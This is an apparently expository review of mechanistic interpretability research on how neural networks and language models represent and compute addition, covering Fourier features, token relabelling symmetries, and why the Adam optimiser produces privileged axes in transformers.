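Convolution is defined for all lists, including ones with 0.5 in two places, but the network only has to handle lists with a single 1 (one-hot inputs). Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, point out that infinitely many functions give the right answers on one-hot inputs and differ elsewhere. Which one the network learns depends on the learning algorithm. A ReLU network doesn't have to be linear in each input separately. If it did, its values on one-hot pairs would determine its values on all other pairs, and convolution would be the only solution.

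Even so, Mallinar and colleagues found that two quite different methods both learned convolution-like structure when trained to add modulo 61. One was a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. The researchers alternated between fitting it and stretching the input directions that most affected its predictions. The other was a neural network with one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs. In both cases, the matrix describing the important input directions had blocks with constant diagonals that wrap around at the edges. Such blocks are called circulant matrices, and they represent convolutions (or, in a mirrored version, convolutions with the entries in reverse order).

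Mallinar and colleagues then supplied convolutional structure in advance by passing the one-hot inputs through a circulant matrix with random entries. Networks trained on 17.5 per cent of the pairs reached 100 per cent test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data. With plain one-hot inputs, they had not reached that accuracy after 3,000 passes. This is good evidence that convolution is the structure a network needs to discover in this task, and that one-hot encoding does not provide it.

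It is weaker evidence for the Fourier account itself. Every circulant matrix is diagonal in the Fourier basis, but one can also describe it without waves, as a matrix in which each entry depends only on the difference between two positions. A random circulant matrix also generally contains all frequencies, whereas the networks in the 2023 study relied on a handful. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant features carries out the Fourier algorithm exactly, but their proof, unlike their experiments, assumes training on every pair and a separate set of features for each possible answer.

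### Multiplying with ReLU

Becker-Kahn comes close to concluding that the Fourier basis makes the operation "uniquely easy to do using matrix multiplications". This is right when one of the two numbers is fixed. For example, adding 4 to any x is a shift by four places, and the matrix that performs this shift is diagonal in the Fourier basis. But in the task both numbers vary, so addition in the Fourier basis requires multiplying a coefficient that depends on x by one that depends on y, which no fixed matrix can do.

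The difficulty depends on the kind of unit. A unit that squares its input computes products directly, while a ReLU unit computes them only together with the unwanted terms described earlier. Mallinar and colleagues used squaring units, as did *Alternating Gradient Flows*, a 2025 theory of how two-layer networks learn features.

In the original one-hot basis, by contrast, ReLU can multiply exactly, because ReLU(u + v − 1) equals uv when u and v are each 0 or 1. A network could add modulo 113 without error by giving every pair of tokens its own hidden unit, but it would need 12,769 units, and the network in question had 512. The Fourier basis requires far fewer products, but each one is harder to compute. Which basis is better depends on the network's width and the penalty on its weights, which the encoding does not determine.

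### How many frequencies

The convolution argument, taken literally, calls for every frequency. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the identity behind this, which in the present notation is

(1/p) Σₖ exp(2πik(x + y − c)/p) = 1 if c = x + y modulo p, and 0 otherwise

All p terms have equal weight. A network can leave most of them out because it doesn't have to produce a perfect one-hot list, and a few frequencies are enough to score the right answer clearly higher than the others.

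The number of frequencies a network keeps varies between networks with the same encoding. According to McCracken and colleagues, earlier work found three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers and about n/2, which is all of them, in one-layer networks without attention. A one-hot encoding can't determine this number, because the Fourier transform of a one-hot vector, exp(−2πikx/p), has magnitude 1 at every frequency.

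*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) tests encodings in which some frequencies are stronger than others. It represents the number a by a fixed template shifted a places around the circle. One-hot encoding is the special case where the template is a single 1. In an experiment modulo 20, the template combined three waves, with strengths of 10 at frequency 1, 5 at frequency 3 and 2.5 at frequency 5. The frequencies the network learned followed those in the template. So an encoding can influence which waves a network uses, but one-hot encoding gives all frequencies equal strength.

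### The trained weights

Becker-Kahn's derivation depends only on the task and the form of the inputs, so it holds whatever the network's weights are. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied had the same task and inputs while it was still memorising its training pairs. So did their networks trained with dropout, whose embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis.

The measure of error doesn't settle the question either. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) rewrites both the addition task and the network in the Fourier basis, where the task becomes diagonal. This makes the analysis easier, but it leaves the squared error unchanged because the transform preserves lengths. He and colleagues therefore ask separately how gradient-based training, starting from random weights, arrives at the waves that make up this basis.

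Becker-Kahn accepted part of this in the comments, saying that the post did not claim to explain the whole algorithm and aimed only to show why it might be more natural than some people had thought. The post succeeds in that narrower aim. It can be proved that if a network adds modulo 113 by combining the two inputs in a way that is linear in each, the Fourier planes are the right coordinates for describing it. The ablations and the fits to a particular network's activations test whether its weights implement such a combination.

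### An explanation after the discovery

One commenter complained that the explanation came too late, since Nanda and Lieberum had found the algorithm nine and a half months earlier. The commenter compared the post to a mathematics professor who calls a step in a proof trivial, is asked why, and needs ten minutes of thought to confirm that it is. The commenter would have been "far more impressed" if similar reasoning had predicted in advance what a network does.

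Becker-Kahn replied that he had never called the algorithm trivial, obvious or simple in the post, and had described his judgments there as subjective. He argued that mathematical work on interpretability often has to begin by reacting to experimental findings, and that in mathematical physics, for example, ideas that started this way later produced predictions. He also pointed to Nanda's remark that another researcher had "roughly predicted" the algorithm. Shah likewise mentioned someone who came up with it independently after being asked how they would solve the problem if they were a transformer. The critic apologised for the tone and came to think that finding a frame in which a result looks natural is useful progress.

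The complaint is still partly justified. An elegant reason for a result is easy to find once the result is known, and people might have found an equally elegant one for a different algorithm. The report of a prediction is some evidence against the complaint, but it is second-hand and only approximate, and nobody in the thread described the reasoning behind the prediction.

A better test is whether the same reasoning works on a new task. For multiplication modulo a prime, it implies that the waves of the multiplicative group should reveal simple structure where the ordinary waves do not. Nguyen found this modulo 113 and, in follow-up experiments, for ten primes from 59 to 113, where the networks used between four and seven key frequencies. This is what one would expect from Becker-Kahn's argument, though Nguyen did not set out to test it. When Nguyen repeated the training modulo 113 with the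 same task and encoding but different random starting weights, about 80 per cent of the runs showed the mechanism.

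## Does the same argument hold for ordinary addition?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Becker-Kahn's argument in the comments on the *Short Remark* post. Adding one-hot numbers without taking a remainder is also a convolution. If being a convolution were enough to make a network learn the Fourier basis, networks trained on ordinary addition should learn it too, and Shah guessed that they don't. He expected a network that generalised almost perfectly to learn an embedding that turns each token back into a size, and then to add the sizes.

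The premise of the objection is correct, since the argument does hold for ordinary addition. For the numbers 0 to 9, the sums run from 0 to 18, and the convolution formula works with ordinary subtraction in place of subtraction modulo p. If we pad the lists to 19 entries and work modulo 19, no sum is large enough to wrap around, so the Fourier derivation also works unchanged.

### Why wraparound matters

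Becker-Kahn replied that the distinction between the two tasks confused him. Adding numbers without taking a remainder is the same as adding them modulo anything larger than the largest sum. If someone claims to be adding modulo 113 but only uses pairs with sums of 112 or less, nobody can tell that a modulus is involved. Shah agreed, and said his point was about training on examples that never wrap around, whatever the task is called.

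Suppose a network represents each number x by a size s(x), so that s(x) + s(y) = s(x + y). For ordinary addition, s(x) = x works, which places the numbers along a line. Modulo 113, adding 1 to itself 113 times gives 0, so 113 · s(1) = s(0) = 0. Then s(1) is 0, and so is every other size. A circle avoids this problem because 113 equal steps around it lead back to the start. A network could still add sizes and subtract 113 when the total is too large, but that takes an extra step. Ordinary addition has no wraparound, so both the line and the circle work without that step.

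The Fourier basis also loses its uniqueness. Bamieh's proof relied on the fact that n shifts return a list to where it began, which forces the eigenvalues onto the unit circle. Ordinary addition never wraps around like this, so the restriction doesn't apply. The powers of any number turn addition into multiplication, as the powers of ten did earlier, and waves are just the case where that number lies on the unit circle.

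### Shah's evidence for sizes

Shah cautiously offered two pieces of evidence. He had heard that a language model represented the number of characters in a token as a magnitude, which helped it judge whether a line of code had passed 80 characters. He also linked to a study in which a network trained on ordinary addition had learned magnitudes. But he called its setting "highly unusual", because the architecture adds the two embeddings before doing anything else, and he cited it only as evidence that networks learn magnitudes when forced to.

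*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) shows how a network can arrange its number embeddings along a line. If two pairs of numbers in the training set have the same sum, the paper's theory requires their embeddings to have the same sum too. Since 1 + 3 = 2 + 2, the embedding of 2 must lie halfway between those of 1 and 3. With enough such equations, the embedding of every number k has the form a + kb, which spaces the embeddings evenly along a line. Points on a circle don't satisfy these equations, and Shah said that adding embeddings "wouldn't work in a Fourier basis". That is slightly too strong, since the Pizza algorithm uses a midpoint, which is half the sum of two points on a circle.

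*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) complicates the line-length example. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model's average internal states for character counts from 1 to 150 in the current line follow a curve that twists through six dimensions. The count still looks like a magnitude to a linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the model's internal values. The probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect.

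Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. First, to fit 150 counts there, the model would need either a huge range of values or steps too small to tell apart. Second, a curve lets an attention head detect when the end of a line of text is near, by rotating the curve so that each count matches a line width slightly larger than itself. The counts are in order along the curve, so Shah was partly right, but the model doesn't store them as a single number.

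### Training on sums from scratch

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, reported an early result close to Shah's guess. They trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion weights, from random weights on sums of two numbers up to 260, with every number a single token. The trained network had no Fourier peaks in its embedding or in its later layers' contributions to the answer. It got 94.44 per cent of the test sums right, and its mistakes were often off by one, as one would expect from a network that adds sizes and reads off the total slightly imprecisely.

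The same architecture did better when it started from weights already trained on ordinary text, reaching 99.74 per cent accuracy and showing clear Fourier peaks. With the smaller GPT-2, Zhou and colleagues kept only the embeddings from the text-trained model and trained everything else from scratch, which raised accuracy from 53.95 to 100 per cent. Fourier features therefore help with ordinary addition, even though training on the sums alone did not produce them.

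Fu, Zhou and colleagues ran the fullest test so far in *Convergent Evolution* (2026). They trained transformers from scratch, each with about 300 million weights, on examples of the form a + b = c. They used two optimisers (procedures for adjusting the weights), Muon and AdamW, with two random seeds for each. They gave every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token and split longer numbers into blocks of three digits.

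In one version, both numbers and their sum stayed below 1,000, so each fit in a single token. There are only about 500,000 such pairs, and the networks went through them roughly 1,000 times. The results varied with the optimiser and the seed. With AdamW, one network grokked and the other never generalised. The Muon networks had Fourier peaks, but not at the periods one would expect from decimal numbers (waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps). Probes for the remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 did about as well as guessing.

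Fu and colleagues explain that these sums look the same modulo 1,000 as they do modulo 1,111. The examples therefore don't favour one period over another, which is the same problem as in Becker-Kahn's puzzle.

This supports Shah less than it first seems to. A network that added on a clock with 1,111 hours would also have peaks at unexpected periods and fail all of those probes. The experiment also doesn't check whether the embeddings lie on a line. It shows that single-token addition doesn't lead to a consistent representation, which is evidence against a general prediction of decimal waves. It doesn't show that these networks add sizes.

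The other version used numbers of up to nine digits, and all the networks showed the same pattern. Both optimisers produced sharp peaks and nearly perfect probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. This is because the numbers are split into three-digit tokens, so each output token is the sum of two input tokens and any carry, modulo 1,000. In 250,700 + 400,600 = 651,300, for example, the last tokens add up to 1,300, so the network has to output 300 and carry 1. The next token is 250 + 400 + 1 = 651. Although the problem as a whole is ordinary addition, splitting it into tokens introduces the wraparound that Shah thought was crucial.

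Fu and colleagues also projected the number embeddings onto a circle and tried to read the last digit from the angle. This worked for 84 per cent of test numbers in a nine-digit network and 11 per cent in a single-token network, where guessing would give 10 per cent. To check that this was due to splitting the numbers into tokens and not to their length, they trained networks on six-digit addition with two sets of tokens. The peaks and working probes appeared with three-digit blocks but not with tokens that held up to six digits.

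Changing the number base changed the periods. Networks trained in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes for remainders failed. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, since 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of smaller numbers with no common factor. But neither is 113, and Nanda and colleagues' networks learned to add modulo 113 using waves whose frequencies differed from run to run. The base-16 networks may have found a similar solution that probes for remainders can't detect.

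### A Fourier spike is not yet a usable feature

*Convergent Evolution* also warns against reading too much into a Fourier spectrum, the list of how strongly each wave is present. Language models trained on text have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the spectrum of their number embeddings. A count of how often each number appears in the training text has spikes at the same periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. That count involves no network, so a spike alone doesn't show that something has learned arithmetic.

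To find out which spikes are usable, Fu and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and probed their embeddings for remainders. They report the results as Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score. A κ of 85 for the last digit means the probe is right about 86 per cent of the time.

| Source of the numbers' representation | κ for remainder modulo 2 | κ for remainder modulo 10 |
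|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Token counts, with no network | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM has more power at period 10 than the transformer, yet a linear probe can't recover the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. Theorem 1 in the paper explains how this can happen. If the numbers are grouped by their remainder modulo T, the power at period T and its harmonics (the waves that fit a whole number of times into T steps) measures how far apart the groups' average embeddings are. A linear probe also needs the embeddings within each group to be close enough together, which the power doesn't measure.

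The first part of the theorem is that a linear probe needs some of this power to beat guessing. If there is none, all the groups have the same average. Logistic regression, the type of probe used in the experiments, can't beat guessing in this case, because its best fit is to ignore the embedding. The paper concludes the same for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers sit at −2, 1 and 1 on a line, and three odd numbers at 2, −1 and −1. Both averages are 0, but a cut at 0 still sorts four of the six correctly.

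The second part is that even a large amount of power is not enough. The proof places each number n on a line at

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

where ⌊n/T⌋ counts the complete blocks of T numbers before n. A sets the distance between the groups, and B spreads out the members of each group. For T = 2, A = 1 and the numbers 0 to 7, three choices of B give:

| B | Positions of 0, 2, 4, 6 | Positions of 1, 3, 5, 7 | Odd total minus even total | Most numbers one cut can sort |
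|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 4 | 8 of 8 |
| 1.5 | 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2.5, 4, 5.5 | 4 | 5 of 8 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between the two totals determines the power at period 2, so that power is the same in all three rows. In the first row, a cut at 0.5 separates even from odd. In the second row, even and odd numbers alternate along the line, and with 1,000 numbers the best cut would sort only 50.1 per cent correctly. The third row is e(n) = n, the size representation Shah had in mind. It contains as much of the period-2 wave as the first row, but neighbouring frequencies are slightly stronger, so no spike would stand out.

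The LSTM's embeddings resemble the second row in many dimensions. Their spread within each group is very uneven and obscures the distance between the groups. Residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, reduced this unevenness and made the probes work much better. The training text matters too. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, drawn according to the overall frequencies, a transformer still developed the spikes, but the probes did no better than chance.

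Fu and colleagues list the 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues among those that inferred modular structure from spectra. The warning applies to that study's sparse embedding but not to its ablations, which tested whether the network used the key frequencies. Token counts also probably don't explain the sparse embedding, because the training pairs were a random sample in which all 113 numbers appeared about equally often.

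### How pretrained language models add

Language models trained on text are a harder case because nobody chose their training examples to teach addition. Researchers first proposed three accounts of how these models add.

According to Zhou and colleagues (2024), long waves give the approximate size of the answer, and short waves give remainders, such as whether it is even. When a GPT-2-XL model fine-tuned on addition computed 15 + 93 = 108, the hidden layer in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. They tested the account by removing waves. Without the long waves in the hidden layers, accuracy fell from 99.74 to 35.89 per cent. The wrong answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the correct last digit. Without the short waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78.36 per cent, and the errors were smaller than 6. So the model used something like an approximate size and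 a set of remainders.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) modelled the internal state for a number a as a point on a generalised helix, a line that also winds around several circles. The point's position depends on a itself and on a cosine and a sine of a at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argued that three models with six to eight billion weights add by the Clock method, combining the points for a and b into the point for a + b.

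Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by patching, inserting an internal state into a run on a different sum and measuring how much the matching answer's score rises. In GPT-J, one of the three models, the true state raised the score by 8.34 and the fitted helix raised it by 7.21. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix by only 3.09. The line therefore adds little, which is a problem for an account based on sizes alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that plain linear addition would be less accurate because the linear part is noisy. They could not isolate the step in which the model multiplies cosines and sines, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the model uses.

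On the third account, there is no single algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual hidden units in four models, including GPT-J, and described what they found as a "bag of heuristics". For example, one unit in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, a digit pattern or two equal inputs. Each unit raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer gets the highest score because it fits many rules. About 200 units per layer were enough for most of the model's accuracy, and 91 per cent of these matched at least one rule. Switching off the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent.

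Nikankin and colleagues consider Fourier features only a partial view of this mechanism. They also acknowledge that they defined the rules themselves, so they might have sorted the same units differently with another list. Their rules overlap with the waves. A unit that responds to multiples of 5 follows a remainder rule, but its activity also repeats with period 5. A unit that responds to a range of results gives an approximate size, as the long waves do.

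*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connected the units to the waves. The researchers asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later turns 14 into February. It does not add modulo 12, even though it represents the names of the 12 months on a circle. When the researchers patched the internal state from a question about months into a plain sum, the model gave the expected total, or that total plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases.

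Much of this addition happens in 28 hidden units of one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's units. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other units in the layer left it at 86 per cent. The 28 units fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A unit in the period-5 group responds to particular remainders modulo 5, much like one of Nikankin's rules. But each unit also contributes an arrow in a plane, and the group's arrows add up to one that points to the correct remainder on a circle.

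Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, uses 6 + 8 as an example in its companion page, *a geometric calculator*. On the period-5 circle, 6 and 8 become 1 and 3, which add to 4. On the period-10 circle, 6 + 8 also gives 4. Both results fit 4, 14 and 24 equally well, so the model needs longer periods to identify 14.

This is good evidence that heuristics and Fourier features can be descriptions of the same units at different scales. One unit looks like a simple rule, and a group of units computes a position on a circle. But the evidence comes from a single model, and Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the waves to ten times their natural strength to steer its answers along the circles. They also think they missed some units with long periods.

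Other papers from 2026 leave the question more open. *The Shape of Addition* describes the mechanisms as still debated and proposes that models track carrying as a continuous quantity, then round it with some noise. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* studied comparing quantities rather than addition. It found that heuristics predicted behaviour better than the alternatives it considered, but noted that the same model could also use exact computation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* still builds on the heuristic account, and its list of rules includes remainders.

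### What survives of the encoding argument

Shah's objection refutes the claim that a network will learn the Fourier basis whenever its task is a convolution of one-hot inputs. Single-token addition is such a task, but Zhou and colleagues trained a network on it and found no Fourier peaks. Fu and colleagues obtained representations that changed with the optimiser and the seed.

The objection doesn't affect the derivation for modular addition, where no assignment of sizes respects the wraparound. It also doesn't establish that networks generally add sizes when nothing wraps around. Text-trained models have circles for ordinary sums, probably because of how people write numbers and how tokenisers split them. Those circles keep their decimal periods even for questions about months, where the group has 12 members. Llama-3.1-8B also did badly when Feucht and colleagues asked it directly for sums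 modulo 12. Knowing the group in a task is therefore not enough to predict which waves a text-trained model will use.

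## What in the description depends on labels and coordinates?

Nanda and colleagues found that small networks trained only on modular addition use waves of different frequencies when they start from different weights. Part of this variation comes from how people number the tokens. If we renumbered the 113 tokens, the same weights would have different key frequencies.

We can separate facts about the network from choices of notation by listing the changes of label or coordinate that preserve the task, the architecture and the optimiser. Any part of the description that varies under those changes comes from the notation. For a network trained on addition, a change preserves the task if the renamed addition table is still the addition table. It preserves the architecture if a network of the same design, with suitably adjusted weights, computes the same function. It preserves the optimiser if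 changing the starting weights and then training gives the same result as training first and then making the change, a property called equivariance. This test covers only new names and axes, not larger changes such as translating between causal models with different intermediate steps.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists the changes of coordinate that preserve the function of a small ReLU transformer. The table adds token reordering to that list and compares two optimisers, gradient descent and Adam. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. A rotation here means any change of axes that preserves all lengths and angles.

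| Change that preserves the network's function | Gradient descent unaffected? | Adam unaffected? |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Reorder the hidden units or attention heads | Yes | Yes |
| Multiply a ReLU unit's input weights by a positive number and divide its output weights by the same number | No | No |
| Rotate the coordinates inside an attention head | Yes | No |
| Rotate the vector passed between layers | Yes | No |

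Multiplying a unit's input weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. It also makes the gradients of the input weights ten times smaller, so both optimisers train the rescaled unit differently. The relative size of a unit's input and output weights is therefore partly a product of training.

### Multiplying the labels

We can relabel the numbers modulo 7 by giving each number x the label u = 3x mod 7. No two numbers get the same label, because 3 and 7 have no common factor greater than 1. Adding the labels of two numbers modulo 7 gives the label of their sum, because 3(x + y) = 3x + 3y. For example, 2 + 4 = 6 becomes 6 + 5 = 4 modulo 7.

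| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 3x mod 7 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| cos(2π·3x/7) | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 |

The wave in the last row has frequency 3 in terms of x. Because 3x and u differ by a multiple of 7, the angles 2π·3x/7 and 2πu/7 differ by whole turns, so cos(2π·3x/7) = cos(2πu/7). The same wave therefore has frequency 1 in terms of u. This relabelling also turns frequency 1 into 2 and frequency 2 into 3.

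With a prime modulus, multiplying all the token labels by a suitable number turns any given frequency into any other. The starting weights are random and the training pairs are a random sample, so training is just as likely to produce the relabelled network as the original. Each of the 56 frequencies modulo 113 should therefore turn up equally often over many runs. The circular order in which a particular network arranges its tokens is a fact about its weights, but whether we call that order frequency 14 or frequency 1 depends on how we label the tokens.

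McCracken and colleagues use this relabelling to compare hidden units. After giving every unit frequency 1, they found that units from a simple network, a Pizza network and a Clock network looked alike modulo 59. The relabelling also turns the approximate cosets into runs of neighbouring numbers. The paper's formula appears to reverse the relabelling, since for frequency 3 modulo 7 it gives frequency 2 rather than 1, but this doesn't affect the idea.

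But relabelling each unit separately discards some information. A single relabelling applies to the whole network, so it can't turn several frequencies into 1 at once. Setting u = 14x mod 113 turns 14, 42, 41, 52 and 35, the key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' main network, into 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54. There are still five frequencies, and one is still three times another. Relabelling also only reorders the wrong answers, so the gap of 2.41 between the right answer's score and the closest wrong score stays the same.

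With two frequencies, only their ratio matters. The 1,540 possible pairs modulo 113 fall into 28 classes, and relabelling can turn one pair into another only if both are in the same class. Two networks with different pairs may therefore be the same network with different labels, or they may really differ.

Composite moduli allow less freedom to relabel. Modulo 6, the only multipliers that share no factor with 6 except 1 are 1 and 5, and multiplying by 5 reverses the direction of each wave. Frequency 3, which separates odd from even, stays at 3. In general, relabelling preserves the largest common factor of the frequency and the modulus, so a network can have a real preference for some frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found such a preference modulo 66, where all their architectures favoured frequencies that divide the modulus.

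We can also shift the labels. If every input x becomes x + s, each answer c must become c + 2s to keep the addition table correct. This changes the phase of every wave, so the absolute phases depend on the labels. The algorithm works because a unit's output phase is the sum of its two input phases, and this relation still holds after the shift. Multiplying and shifting are the only relabellings that preserve the addition table modulo a prime.

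### Reordering the tokens

A small example shows how Nguyen's reordering turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before returning to 1. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm to base 3:

| Number x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm of x | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying numbers modulo 7 means adding their base-3 logarithms modulo 6. For example, 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 6 modulo 7. The logarithms of 4 and 5 add up to 9, which leaves 3 modulo 6, and 3 is the logarithm of 6. For a network with one-hot inputs, multiplying the numbers 1 to 6 modulo 7 and adding the numbers 0 to 5 modulo 6 are the same task.

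The spectrum depends on which order the analyst uses. Consider the wave χ(x) = exp(2πi·log x/6), with χ(0) = 0, where log x is the discrete logarithm. In logarithm order it has a single frequency. In the usual order, its strength at frequency k is the size of

S(k) = Σₓ χ(x) · exp(−2πikx/7)

For any nonzero k, let y = kx. Since log x = log y − log k, χ(x) = χ(y)/χ(k), and therefore S(k) = S(1)/χ(k). Dividing by χ(k) changes only the phase, because χ(k) has size 1. S(k) therefore has the same size for every nonzero k, and S(0) is 0 because the values of χ add up to 0. So χ, which has a single frequency when the inputs are ordered by log x, is spread equally over all six nonzero frequencies when they are ordered by x.

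This explains a result in Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*. They trained transformers to multiply modulo 97 and found that the networks used all frequencies equally, with a bias towards cosines. A wave of even frequency in logarithm order has the same value at x and −x, so its ordinary Fourier transform contains only cosines, which may account for the bias.

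Another of their experiments fits the logarithm account better than their spectra do. A new network had more trouble learning multiplication when they gave it a frozen embedding from a network trained on addition. It learned faster from small training sets when they instead froze the addition network's other weights and trained only the embedding and output tables. We would expect both results if the two tasks use the same machinery with the tokens in a different order.

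Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, had already made the connection explicit. They wrote down weights that multiply modulo a prime by using waves in the discrete logarithm, with a separate hidden unit for zero. They then trained a network with 500 hidden units modulo 97 and found that its weights were periodic when reordered by discrete logarithm. They measured periodicity on these reordered weights, although Nguyen groups their work with the studies that used the ordinary transform. So a compact account of networks that multiply was available two years before Nguyen extended it to the ReLU transformer used for addition.

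Doshi and colleagues also conjecture that standard networks generalise on modular tasks of the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)), which become addition once the inputs and outputs are recoded. Multiplication has this form, with logarithms for g₁ and g₂. They did not prove the conjecture, but in their experiments test performance differed clearly between tasks that fit the form and tasks that don't.

The choice of base is also a matter of notation. Nguyen found key frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 using powers of 3. Another base would multiply all the logarithms by an odd number and could turn frequency 47 into 1. But frequency 56 is the same in every base, because 56 times any odd number equals 56 modulo 112. Its wave is +1 for squares modulo 113 and −1 for the other nonzero numbers, so Nguyen's network treats squares and non-squares differently whatever base we choose.

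### Axes in the hidden layer

The same test applies to coordinates inside the network. ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, which makes the units a privileged basis. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, and no adjustment of the weights before and after the layer can correct this for every input.

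Most hidden units in the 2023 network each work mainly at one frequency. This is a fact about the network, since reordering the units along with their weights makes no difference. Mixing the units would destroy the pattern, but it would also produce a layer that the architecture doesn't allow.

### Axes in the residual stream

The residual stream is the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. All reading and writing goes through weight matrices, so we can rotate the stream and build the reverse rotation into every matrix that reads from it without changing the network's outputs. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out two exceptions: an output table that training can't change and normalisation weights that treat each coordinate separately. Without these, the architecture gives no coordinate of the stream a special role.

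Trained language models nevertheless have special coordinates. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large models take values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, investigated why in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). In a model with 200 million weights, they found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer.

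"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" measured alignment with the axes by kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of the residual stream should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes:

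- **Normalisation.** They replaced the model's normalisation step with one that works the same in every rotated basis. The outliers remained.
- **Rounding errors.** They rotated the weights of a trained model, which hardly changed its loss.
- **The layers' shared axes.** They trained a model with a fixed rotation between the axes of the stream and the axes in which the layers compute. The outliers followed the layers' axes. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared, and the model learned just as well.

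By elimination, they suspected Adam, but said they had not proved it.

### Why Adam prefers some axes

On its first step, Adam divides each weight's gradient by its own size, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. Ignoring the sign and the learning rate, a gradient of (5, 0) gives a step of (1, 0). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (3, 4), the step should rotate with it to (0.6, 0.8), but Adam gives (1, 1). *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that gradient descent doesn't have this problem. According to *Do Words Matter?* (2026), the starting weights also favour certain axes if each is drawn from a uniform distribution, while weight decay treats all rotations alike.

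Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-weight model with Adam and with gradient descent plus momentum. The kurtosis rose more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam but stayed at the bell-curve value throughout training with gradient descent, even though gradient descent took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

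Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same contrast in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for gradient descent. But gradient descent also produced their worst model, so its low kurtosis could reflect poorer learning. They then built OrthoAdam, which does Adam's calculations in a rotated basis. Together with a change to attention, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. This is stronger evidence that Adam's axes cause the high kurtosis, because OrthoAdam keeps Adam's speed.

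Kurtosis measures whether the large values line up with the axes, so the result doesn't show that they were useless. A large component spread over all coordinates would also give a kurtosis near 3. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers help a network rescale its activations through normalisation. When the researchers gave networks other ways to rescale, the outliers shrank. Rescaling could explain why some values are large, and Adam could explain why they sit on single coordinates.

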